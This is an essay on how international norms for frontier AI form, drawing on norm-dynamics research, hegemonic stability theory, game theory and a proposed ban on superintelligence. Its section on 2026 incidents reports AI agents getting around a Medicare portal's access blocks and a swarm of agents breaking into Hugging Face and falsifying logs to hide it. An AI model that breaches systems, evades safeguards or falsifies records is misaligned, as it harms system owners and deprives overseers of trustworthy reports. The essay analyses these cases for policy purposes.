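# How international norms on frontier AI form, and whether a leading state must act first

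## What an international norm is and which ones are proposed for frontier AI

An international norm is a shared expectation among states about what they may and may not do, whether or not a treaty records it. Governments, researchers and campaigners have proposed several for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The proposals range from a duty to report accidents to a ban on building some systems. People disagree about how any of them could become established. One view is that a leading state must restrain itself before others will, and another is that public opinion must change before any government acts.

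A few private companies build frontier AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the two countries as the centres of most frontier development. A leading state is one whose conduct matters more than that of other states because of its power or its share of the technology. For frontier AI, the leading states are the United States first and China second.

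### The parts of a norm

The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, breaks this definition into an actor, an action that others expect of that actor, and a sense that the actor ought to perform it. A community must share this understanding in enough detail that its members could identify a violator. The statement "Good governments ought to regulate elections to ensure they are free and fair" meets these criteria.

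Behavior without the "ought" is only a habit. American adults drink coffee in the morning, to use Jurkovich's example, but nobody shames those who don't. If the "ought" applies to no particular actor, it is a moral principle. Everyone in a town may agree that nobody should have to live on the streets, yet people may go on living there for years because no one in particular has failed in a duty. Jurkovich also distinguishes norms from conduct that a community praises but does not demand. In 2017 donors, most of them states, pledged six billion dollars in aid for civilians in Syria. She does not count the praise for these pledges as evidence of a norm, because she doubts that a state that failed to pay would have suffered for it.

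Much of what governments have said about AI sets out only principles. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, report that critics of two 2023 international texts on "responsible" military AI complained mainly that neither explained what "responsible" meant. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, points out that governments find principles easier to agree on because a principle lets them leave unclear who has to do what.

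### Treaties, soft law and technical standards

A treaty is a written agreement that international law makes binding on the states that accept it. Soft law consists of written commitments without legal force, such as declarations and codes of conduct. Most international rules on AI so far are soft law. Some governments prefer soft law to treaties. Finnemore notes that many of them consider treaty-making too slow for digital technology, and that a political agreement does not need a vote in the US Senate.

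A technical standard specifies how to build, test or connect a product. Engineers, companies or standards bodies usually write these standards. Sweijs and Romansky call them "small n" norms, to distinguish them from the "big N" norms that governments promote for the conduct of states. Some standards spread through repetition alone. Finnemore gives the example of network engineers, who came to prefer one protocol for managing devices because they kept using it.

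Any of these instruments may express a norm, and any may exist without one. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, so the treaty did not oblige it to give them up. Yet its officials felt a need to explain why they kept mines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink take the explanations as a sign that Washington recognised an emerging norm, since otherwise it would have had nothing to justify. By contrast, the United States has ratified the UN convention against torture, but there seems to be no norm behind it, at least among the American public. In a 2016 Reuters poll that Jurkovich cites, 63% of Americans called torture "often" or "sometimes" justified and only 15% said it never was. Saudi Arabia is an example at the level of governments. It signed the convention on discrimination against women with reservations, and Finnemore observes that complaints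 that these defeat the treaty's purpose have achieved little.

Scholars disagree about how to prove that a norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that researchers can find evidence of norms in the justifications people give for their actions. Jurkovich answers that people also justify good deeds that nobody required of them, so only the reaction to a violation is good evidence. The two tests give similar results for land mines, where American officials were excusing a departure from what others expected. They give different results for AI, because a government's praise for its own safety testing is very little evidence of a norm, and much less than its rebuke of another government for having no tests.

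### Proposal, adoption and compliance

People discussing AI norms often conflate three questions: whether someone has proposed a norm, whether governments have adopted it, and whether they follow it when doing so requires them to give something up.

Sweijs and Romansky compared thirteen international initiatives on AI, seven of them about military uses. They found wide agreement that military AI should respect existing international law, but little further agreement that could guide what states do. Jurkovich warns against calling a campaign a norm before it has succeeded, since many such campaigns, perhaps most, never do. "Candidate norm" is therefore a safer term for nearly everything proposed for frontier AI.

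Adoption means that governments accept the expectation as applying to them, in a declaration, a vote or a law. It comes in degrees. Finnemore and Sikkink accept that a norm may hold in one region but not another, and that some norms command much wider agreement than others. A state may also profess to follow a norm for the sake of its reputation or a seat in the discussion, without changing its conduct, which Sweijs and Romansky call "norm signalling". Other states interpret the wording so broadly that it permits doubtful conduct.

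Compliance with a norm is informative mainly when it requires a state to give up something it values. A country with no frontier developer gives up almost nothing when it accepts a limit on training AI systems. The United States or China would lose a commercial advantage, and possibly a military one, by accepting the same limit, so a long list of signatories may be weak evidence that the norm would hold. A breach also doesn't prove that no norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately define norms separately from behaviour, because a researcher who infers the norm from behaviour can no longer ask whether one affects the other.

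### The main candidates

Five candidates for frontier AI recur. Put in Jurkovich's form, with an actor and an action, they would require the following:

- States would have to keep a human being in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons and of other major military decisions.
- Developers, the companies and laboratories that train frontier systems, would have to test a new system for dangerous capabilities before they release it, and governments would have to see that they do.
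- A government that learned of a serious AI incident would have to notify other governments that the incident could affect.
- Governments would have to limit how fast their developers let AI systems take over the work of building more capable AI systems.
- Every state would have to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms human beings across cognitive tasks, until agreed conditions were met.

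Most of these proposed norms apply to both governments and companies. A developer's promise to test its own models can help an international norm form, but such testing becomes part of the norm only when governments expect one another to insist on it.

Some specialists object to proposing new norms for military AI, arguing that humanitarian and human rights law already covers it and that talk of new norms draws effort away from applying that law. According to Sweijs and Romansky, others reply that existing law does apply, but that someone has to work out how. Talks on autonomous weapons have been slow partly because China, Russia and the United States disagree.

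The proposed norms also differ in how easily outsiders could verify compliance. Sweijs and Romansky list verifiability among the conditions that help a norm spread, along with enforceability and "adoptability", the norm's fit with the interests and values of the states that matter. Norms on military AI are hard to verify because a weapon with AI may look the same as one without, and its owner can switch modes or install new software after inspectors leave. Training a frontier model is easier to observe because it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and the most detailed plan for a ban on superintelligence relies on this.

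### The proposal to ban superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, released the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and kept under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in". More than 15,000 people had signed by the end of that day, and the AI Safety Newsletter later reported more than 50,000 signatures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the signatories the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, and the former Donald Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

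The signatories describe their demand in different ways. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement of adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers see a significant chance of human extinction. The wording is stricter than his description, since nobody could build such a system until both conditions were met. But the text does not specify who should impose the prohibition, on whom, or who would judge the scientific consensus, so by Jurkovich's test it is still a principle.

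In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, proposed a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition. The two states would be the initial members of its executive council and would admit other states to the coalition over time. Member states would prohibit any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), approve and monitor each run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller runs alone. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site.

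The ceiling is low enough that developers had already passed it with models that anyone can download. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at roughly 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A limit on computing power would also weaken with time. By the estimate they use, better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about fifteen months, a training run at the ceiling would achieve what once took four times as many operations. The draft therefore also has states restrict research on more capable general AI, though Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

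Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might expose secrets, and people would forgo some benefits of better AI. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the agreement. A reader who thinks the chance is far smaller, or who expects researchers to solve the safety problem as AI development continues, has much less reason to accept it. Scher and colleagues say the political will is lacking, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to the full agreement in stages.

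### Two claims about what has to come first

In its strongest form, the claim that a leading state must act first means that no norm forms otherwise, so a single clear exception would refute it. The campaign against landmines looks like such an exception, because Finnemore credits civil society groups and Canada, which went ahead over the objections of more powerful states. That case would not rule out the narrower claim that frontier AI is different because the states that could refuse a norm are also the states where developers build it.

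The claim that a first move is sufficient means that a norm follows whenever a leading state acts first. Finnemore's account of commercial cyber-espionage is a reason not to put much faith in a powerful advocate alone. American condemnation did not create a norm, and one began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 members agreed to it. But condemning a practice is easier than making a sacrifice, so the case does not show how other states would respond if a leading state made one. The weakest form of the claim is that a first move helps, by making a norm more likely or bringing it about sooner. This is much easier to believe but harder to test, because testing it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the first move.

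A state may also be indispensable to a norm without acting first, that is, without adopting a restraint before others have promised to do the same. It must still join before the norm is needed. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted without global enforcement, they estimate that the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. On those figures, an American pause achieves little by itself, and both countries have to take part. That doesn't mean either must go first, since two governments can bind themselves on the same day.

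The claim about public opinion also depends on whose opinion has to change. Scher and colleagues expect political will to follow once people, including world leaders, understand the danger. But advisers may persuade a president whose voters are indifferent, and voters may be convinced long before their government acts. The Statement on Superintelligence makes public support a condition for lifting the prohibition, but not for imposing it. In a US poll that the Future of Life Institute published with the Statement, 64% of respondents held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. This suggests that most Americans already leaned towards restraint and that the obstacle was something other than public opinion. However, the poll comes from an organisation that campaigns for the ban, and people can favour a rule in a survey without caring enough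 to vote on it.

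## How a proposed norm wins over governments

Accounts of how norms gain acceptance usually start from the "norm life cycle", a three-stage model that Finnemore and Sikkink published in 1998. During emergence, campaigners persuade a first group of governments. If that group grows large enough, it reaches a tipping point and a norm cascade begins, in which other states rapidly adopt the norm without much persuasion. The last stage is internalisation, when governments comply without thinking of it as a choice. Different people act at each stage and for different reasons, so a government that ignores a campaign at the start may join readily later.

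### Emergence, cascade and internalisation

New norms begin with norm entrepreneurs, who are the people, groups, firms or states that campaign for them. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped to found the organisation that became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues promoted the first Geneva Convention, which required armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. Finnemore and Sikkink find the motives of such people hard to explain without empathy, altruism or belief in a cause. Governments usually need a more self-interested reason to adopt a norm. Commanders regarded captured medical staff as spoils of war, and the Red Cross had to convince them that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims.

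Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work through. Some create their own, as Dunant did, while others use a standing body such as the UN or the World Bank, whose other purposes then shape the norm. The choice affects how much pressure they can apply. The World Bank can press poor states because they need its money, but a network of campaigners can rarely coerce a powerful state and has to persuade it. The same is true of anyone who wants the United States or China to restrain its AI developers.

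Norm entrepreneurs usually get a norm written into international rules before it reaches its tipping point. Governments then know what counts as a violation and can coordinate their response. Such rules aren't strictly necessary, since women's suffrage began to spread rapidly between countries before any included it.

During the cascade, governments that have adopted the norm press the rest to follow through praise, censure and sometimes sanctions or rewards. Campaigners and international organisations publicise violations. Finnemore and Sikkink think governments give way because they want to look legitimate, to belong and to be well regarded. Legitimacy abroad also matters at home, because citizens judge their government partly by what other countries say about it.

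Women's suffrage spread slowly at first and then quickly. Twenty states adopted it between 1848, the year of the Seneca Falls convention, and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Every government that gave women the vote before 1930 did so under strong pressure from domestic suffrage organisations, but some later governments acted without such pressure. Domestic campaigns therefore seem to matter most to the earliest adopters. The first states to adopt women's suffrage were New Zealand, Australia and Finland. The United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later, although some of the best-known campaigners came from those two countries.

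Once governments have internalised a norm, hardly anyone debates it, so it is easy to overlook even though it is powerful. Few people now ask whether women should vote or whether an army may attack medics. Habit and professional training both help norms reach this stage. Lawyers, doctors and economists, for example, bring the values of their professions into ministries and international bodies.

### The means of persuasion

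Campaigners for a new norm always compete with older ideas about what is proper, so much depends on how they describe the issue. Political scientists call this framing. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while people called the practice "female circumcision", because many societies value male circumcision. They gained support after they renamed it and presented it as violence against women, which tied it to established human rights norms.

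Campaigners often attach a new norm to one that states already accept. The political scientist Richard Price argues that the ban on chemical weapons lasted partly because people associated the weapons with poison, which states had already prohibited. The link between the two norms is seldom obvious, so campaigners have to construct it.

Some causes may also be easier to frame than others. Sikkink and Margaret Keck argue that norms spread most easily when they concern legal equality or protect vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm, especially if the chain from cause to victim is short. This would explain why campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded, while many of the same people failed to spread temperance. If they are right, a ban on superintelligence starts at a disadvantage, because its supporters cannot yet point to a victim. Price is sceptical of such explanations.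 He argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than some others, yet they are the only ones that states prohibited in this way.

A norm can also win over governments through experts. Peter Haas studied the clean-up of the Mediterranean and found that ecologists prevailed partly because they persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. Professions can block norms too. Many World Bank economists resisted anti-poverty norms because they could not quantify the costs and benefits. AI researchers gained a foothold in government when several countries set up AI safety institutes after the 2023 Bletchley summit, but it was not secure. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, notes that within two years Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes, and the 2025 summit had dropped safety in favour of "AI Action".

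Stigma is the disapproval a government faces for breaking a norm. Campaigners often direct it at individual leaders by publicising the gap between what those leaders say and what they do. Some leaders have changed their human rights policies to repair their image. Finnemore and Sikkink expect states that are insecure about their standing to embrace new norms most eagerly. That suggests stigma will work less well on a leading state, which has less reason to worry about its standing.

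### How many states must join, and which ones

Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it. The twenty states with women's suffrage in 1930 were roughly a third of all states at the time. In May 1997, 60 states, also about a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and by December 124 had accepted the treaty. A third of today's 193 UN members is about 64. The estimate describes where past norms tipped but does not explain why, and Finnemore and Sikkink say that nobody has a theory of when to expect tipping.

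Which states adopt a norm matters as well as how many. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain produced landmines, so their support in 1997 counted for more than that of a country that neither made nor used them. A state may also have influence because others respect it, as South Africa did under Nelson Mandela. A cascade requires some critical states to join, but not all of them. The landmine ban spread without the United States. Sweijs and Romansky add that governments may copy a powerful state because they see an advantage in doing so, even if that state does nothing to promote the norm.

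Which states are critical depends on the norm's purpose. A limit on training needs both the United States and China, but rules on reporting AI accidents would still be of some use if only other countries adopted them.

To see how the number of adopters and their weight interact, suppose nine small states count for 1 each and one large state counts for 4. Each small state adopts the norm once the combined weight of the adopters reaches its threshold. A state with a threshold of 0 adopts without waiting for others, while one with a threshold of 8 waits for either all eight other small states or the large state and four small ones.

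If nine small states have thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the state at 0 adopts the norm and brings the total to 1. No other state has a threshold of 1 or less, so the process stops. If the large state joins first, the total starts at 4. The five small states with thresholds of 4 or less then adopt the norm, which raises the total to 9, enough for the remaining four to adopt it too.

If we leave the large state out again and lower one threshold from 2 to 1, the state at 0 brings in the state at 1, those two bring in the state at 2, and so on until all nine small states have joined.

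| Thresholds of the small states | Does the large state join first? | Small states that adopt the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | No | 1 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Yes | 9 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | No | 9 |

A leader can therefore start a cascade, but so can one slightly more willing small state. An observer can learn little about governments' attitudes from the number of adopters. Attitudes are almost identical in the first and third cases, yet one ends with a single adopter and the other with nine.

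In the third case, nine out of ten states have adopted the norm, far more than a third, but the large state has not. If that state is the one whose companies build the technology, the norm may have changed very little. The example also assumes that the large state does nothing while it stays out. If it threatened the adopters with tariffs, for instance, their thresholds would rise and the cascade might never begin.

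### Opponents and reversals

The life cycle model covers the people who promote norms in much more detail than those who resist them. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, calls the defenders of an established norm "antipreneurs" and argues that they usually have the easier task. A campaigner has to show both that the present arrangement is wrong and that the proposed replacement would work, while an opponent can win on either point, by dismissing the problem as alarmism or by criticizing an untried solution.

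Opponents can also frame a proposed norm. When activists campaigned for global labour standards, critics, mostly in developing countries, described them as protectionism that the North was imposing on the South, and the campaign largely failed. A government that is behind in AI could make a similar complaint about limits on training, since they might preserve other countries' lead.

International procedures often favour the defenders too, because many bodies need consensus or a large majority to change anything, and any one of five states can veto a Security Council resolution. Bloomfield describes how this affected the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. In 2007 China argued that the Security Council should not invoke the principle while the General Assembly was still discussing it. That year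 the UN Secretary-General also asked for a special adviser on the principle, and opponents on the UN's budget committee held up the money until 2010.

The threshold example shows why delay and refusal can be effective. In the case where all nine small states would join without the large one, opponents could persuade the state with a threshold of 3 to refuse. The total would then stop at 3, and five other states would never join. When the large state goes first, a refusal by any one small state keeps only that state out. A leader may therefore be worth having even where the small states could start a cascade themselves, because it makes the cascade harder to stop.

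Norms can also be overturned after governments have accepted them. For centuries states regarded commercial whaling as legitimate. Environmental activists campaigned against it from the 1960s and eventually persuaded the United States and Australia, both whaling nations, to oppose it. Changing the International Whaling Commission's quotas required 75% of the votes, so opponents of whaling recruited more countries to join. Membership rose from 17 in 1979 to 39 in 1982, when the commission set the commercial quota at zero.

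The same rule now protects the ban. In 2015 the commission had 89 members, divided about evenly. To reach 75% from there, Japan and its allies would need about 89 new members, all voting with them. (Bloomfield puts the number at about 45, but that would give them only two thirds.)

Some scholars think such disputes are a normal part of how norms work. Antje Wiener, whose research Bloomfield summarises, found that the governments expected to follow a norm often change its content by arguing about it. In her account, states seldom dispute a broad principle but often argue over the procedures for carrying it out.

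*Things we lost in the fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann 2013) distinguishes arguments over whether a norm applies to a particular case from arguments over whether it is valid at all. Arguments over application leave the norm itself unquestioned, but continued arguments over validity often weaken it. For example, a government disputes the application of a reporting norm if it calls an AI accident too minor to report, and disputes the norm's validity if it says no state owes others such reports.

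*International Norm Disputes* (2023), a later comparison of six disputes, reached a similar conclusion but added that arguments over how a norm applies must not become permanent. In its four contemporary cases, including whaling and the prohibition of torture, states began to attack the norms themselves because they thought the international institutions' procedures were unfair. In the two historical cases, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade, the challengers' relative power mattered instead.

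Bloomfield objects that arguments over application can also damage a norm when it is new. A new norm gains strength from precedents, and an opponent can stop these from accumulating by keeping the norm from applying in case after case. This situation is more relevant to AI, which has few precedents.

The evidence is also limited because, as Bloomfield points out, researchers have mostly studied norms that succeeded, particularly liberal ones promoted by Western campaigners. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that many new norms never reach a tipping point, but their estimate of a third is based on norms that did. Judging how likely a norm is to keep spreading once a third of states have adopted it would also require counting the norms that got that far and then stalled.

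### How shocks open the way

If established norms are well protected, something has to weaken them before governments adopt new ones. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that wars and depressions do this by discrediting the ideas that people blame for them. For example, armies had plundered conquered countries for centuries, but when the Napoleonic wars ended in 1815, France's former victims disagreed about whether to plunder it in return. Britain argued against it and used its diplomatic power to prevail. States then gradually wrote a rule against plunder into treaties.

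Chesterman goes further and argues that major change in international institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the UN followed the Second. The International Atomic Energy Agency came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo on chemical weapons owes much to their use in the trenches. He acknowledges that states can sometimes act quickly, as they did to protect the ozone layer, and contrasts this with their slow response to climate change.

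His examples are all crises that led to a new treaty or institution, which repeats the selection problem. The responses also took a long time. The International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957, twelve years after the atomic bombings of Japan, and the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1993.

Jeffrey Legro, another political scientist whose work Bloomfield draws on, explains why many shocks leave norms unchanged. People usually tolerate an arrangement that works badly and reconsider it only when it fails catastrophically. Even then, the old norm tends to survive unless a credible alternative already has support. A campaign that seems to achieve nothing for years may therefore still matter if it produces the proposal that governments turn to after a disaster.

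### The AI agent incidents of 2026

Between June and September 2026, a series of incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, gave governments a reason to reconsider. The first to involve a government happened on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines during an internal evaluation tried the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent got around the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

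In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also falsified logs to hide the break-in, according to a Reuters report relayed by the broadcaster VOA. OpenAI then reviewed its models' past behaviour and discovered the Medicare breach in August. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI told the Australian government about it on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. In the week before the breach became public, OpenAI disclosed six other cases of misbehaving agents.

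Australia is the clearest case of a government changing its position. In early July, before anyone had noticed the Medicare breach, the assistant technology minister Andrew Charlton said that existing regulators would handle AI safety. Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), published on the website of an independent member of parliament, quotes him as promising to pursue AI safety "through every relevant agency and regulator".

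By November the Australian government had decided to create a single AI safety regulator that could test models and impose significant penalties. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that developers will also have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the government is considering changes to criminal law, including an offence of failing to prevent such behaviour.

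The breach probably caused part of this. It led directly to a rapid review, and the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had complained about the delay as much as about the intrusion, and the new rules address that delay with a reporting duty.

But Australia was going to legislate anyway. Albanese had already promised to put national AI standards into law early in 2027, according to an account of an earlier speech by the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. Charlton said that the breach had confirmed the government's priorities, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Most likely, the government had already decided to have a law, and the incident changed what it would contain and who would enforce it.

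This fits only half of Legro's account. No catastrophe was necessary, since the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". But the government already had a bill in preparation and a new office for AI standards, which made it easy to act. It also met less resistance than Bloomfield would lead us to expect, since OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches.

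After the breach, people argued for new AI rules by linking them to existing ones. The AI researcher Toby Walsh said in Sowetan's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health database* (2026) that "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking", which ties a new rule for AI to an old one against computer crime. The proposed reporting duty also resembles an existing one, which gives Australian firms 72 hours to disclose an intrusion.

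The effect on other governments is less certain. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which mentions recent AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards". The signatories ask for mandatory testing before deployment and shared reporting of serious incidents, and want UN members to explore a new international institution. The initiators cited the Hugging Face attack as evidence of urgency, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays reporting by Politico.

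When leaders cite an incident, that is weak evidence that it changed their minds, because leaders also cite incidents to support what they already wanted. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) describes Australia as having "seized on the breach" to strengthen its case for joining the call. Signing also required little of governments, because the call is not binding.

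At its launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). That is about a tenth of UN members, well short of a third. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported. These governments may have shared the concern about the incidents but disliked the proposed institution. Later that month, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents to each other. VOA mentions the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches as examples of the risk such a channel addresses, but offers no evidence that they led to the agreement.

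Albanese now describes Australia as a first mover. In the threshold example, it is a small state with a low threshold, and other governments' thresholds may or may not be low enough for them to follow. Johanna Weaver, formerly Australia's chief cyber negotiator at the UN, told Sowetan that the country was well placed to lead a campaign for better AI safeguards, but that much would depend on how the United States reacted. The Trump administration has already objected to Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and to its plans to make platforms responsible for the safety of their users.

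## What changes when a leading state acts first

In the threshold example, a large state adopted a norm first, which led nine small states to follow. The example assumed that the small states cared what the large one did but did not explain why. One reason is that a leading state may take on burdens that no other state would. It can also win governments over with money and prestige, or convince a rival that restraint is safe. Political scientists have studied each of these effects, mostly in trade and arms control, and they disagree about how much cooperation depends on a leader.

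### The theory of hegemonic stability

The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the world economy could be stable only if one country stabilised it. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, describe how his argument grew into hegemonic stability theory, the view that international cooperation depends on a dominant state, or hegemon. Its main examples were British dominance in the late 1800s and American dominance around 1950, when trade and currency exchange were unusually open.

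Kindleberger treated stability as a public good. People can enjoy a public good, such as clean air, without helping to provide it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Every state would like others to provide such a good, but a very large state may benefit so much that it provides the good alone.

Suppose a public good costs 10, and that one large state would gain 12 from it and three smaller states 2 each. The large state pays, keeps a net gain of 2, and the others benefit for free. Now suppose the large state shrinks relative to the others until each of the four would gain 4.5. None would pay 10 alone, but any three could split the cost at about 3.3 each and still gain. On Kindleberger's view, they would fail to do this because each would wait for the others.

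The political scientist Robert Keohane answered that states deal with one another repeatedly, so a state that cheats may lose others' cooperation later. Cooperation could therefore outlast a hegemon's decline. He still thought leaders were useful, since a hegemon can provide the institutions that make later cooperation easier. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, objected that the theory assumes states cannot act collectively. In his models, which drop that assumption, a hegemon's decline may leave states better off overall and spread the benefits more fairly.

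The evidence for the theory is poor. Tests on trade have had mixed results, and Stone and colleagues call the theory "rather thoroughly discredited". Some statistical studies support a link between one power's dominance and the absence of major war, but other scholars dispute this link.

Stone and colleagues still think the distribution of power matters. In their model, the largest state decides how much to demand of states that cooperate, and the others decide whether to join. A very large leader gathers a few states that contribute a lot, and builds institutions for them. A smaller leader gathers more states that each contribute less. If this carries over to AI, a dominant United States might get strict commitments from a few close allies, which would not help much with a norm that also needs China.

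Their model also lets states exclude non-contributors from the benefits, at a cost. Every country would benefit from avoiding a disaster with superintelligence, whether or not it contributed, so each has a reason to let others make the sacrifice. But the United States can withhold advanced chips, and reserving them for countries that accept a norm could give countries another reason to join.

### Persuasion, inducement and reconstruction

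Paying for a public good doesn't make other governments believe in the leader's rules. *Socialization and hegemonic power* (Ikenberry and Kupchan, 1990) describes three ways they might come to believe in them.

A hegemon can spread its norms through persuasion. Its diplomats, universities and cultural exchanges change what foreign elites believe, and those elites then change their countries' policies. With inducement, threats or rewards change the policy first, and belief follows later. Leaders who have given in to a foreign power need to justify it at home, and they look less weak if they say they agree with the policy. People are also uncomfortable acting against their beliefs and tend to adjust those beliefs to fit. Officials who work in the hegemon's institutions may also gradually accept the norms behind them.

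The third route is reconstruction, in which the hegemon occupies or colonises a country and rebuilds its political institutions. Local elites get used to the new institutions and eventually regard them as their own. The United States did this in Germany and Japan after 1945.

Woodrow Wilson's failure in 1919 shows the limits of persuasion. Crowds in France and Britain welcomed him as a hero, and the Versailles Treaty did create the League of Nations that he wanted. But the French and British governments rejected much of the rest of his programme, including low reparations and general disarmament. Ikenberry and Kupchan give two reasons. Victory had strengthened the conservative governments in both countries, so their leaders did not need new ideas. Wilson also had no economic or military help to offer. After 1945 the United States could offer both kinds of help, and it was more successful.

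They conclude that persuasion alone is not enough, that elites matter more than the public, and that norms spread in this way mainly after wars and political crises. They present their cases as a first check on the theory rather than a full test. They also concede that a government acting under pressure may behave just like one that has changed its mind, so it is hard to isolate the effect of belief.

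None of the three routes requires the hegemon to restrain itself, but its own conduct can still undermine its message. The United States spent decades persuading Europeans to give up their empires, then gave them reason to doubt its sincerity by intervening more often in the Third World in the 1960s and 1970s. An American government that urged others to limit AI while its own developers raced ahead would probably meet the same doubts. It would have few alternatives to persuasion with China, because it cannot rebuild Chinese institutions and can offer only limited inducements.

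### Reassuring a rival

A rival may agree that restraint would be better for everyone and still refuse it because it fears a trick. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one superpower could break the deadlock of the Cold War by making a series of small concessions, announcing each in advance and inviting the other side to respond in kind. It would continue for a while even without a response, but keep enough nuclear weapons throughout to deter an attack.

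The political scientist Andrew Kydd later used game theory to work out when such a gesture would be believable. His answer relies on costly signals, which are actions that a state would be unlikely to take unless it was sincere. The gesture must involve a large enough sacrifice to deter a state that plans to exploit its rival, but be safe enough that a state that wants restraint will take the risk. The small steps in Osgood's plan are safe, but an aggressive state could take them too, so a suspicious rival may learn nothing from them.

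### A first move in two different games

Whether it makes sense to act first depends on what the rival wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to race whatever the other does. In an assurance game, each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In the table below, higher numbers mean outcomes a state likes better.

| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Assurance game, for a state with a lead |
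|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains itself alone | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

In both games, a state that holds back while the other races scores 1, on the assumption that falling behind is the worst outcome. Mutual racing scores 2 because it is costly and dangerous but leaves neither side at the other's mercy. The games differ only in the scores for winning the race and for mutual restraint. The prisoner's dilemma assumes that a state would rather win the race, while the assurance game assumes that it would prefer mutual restraint even to winning.

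In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival responds to a first move by racing, because it gets 4 instead of 3. The leader then gets 1, less than the 2 it would get if both raced, so a leader that expects this doesn't make the first move.

Repetition can change this, as Keohane argues. A state that breaks mutual restraint gains 1 immediately (4 instead of 3), but then loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3) if the other side retaliates by racing. If the state cares about each round at least half as much as the one before, these losses add up to at least as much as the gain. But this only works if there are later rounds in which the other side can retaliate, and a state that gained lasting dominance from superintelligence would have no retaliation to fear.

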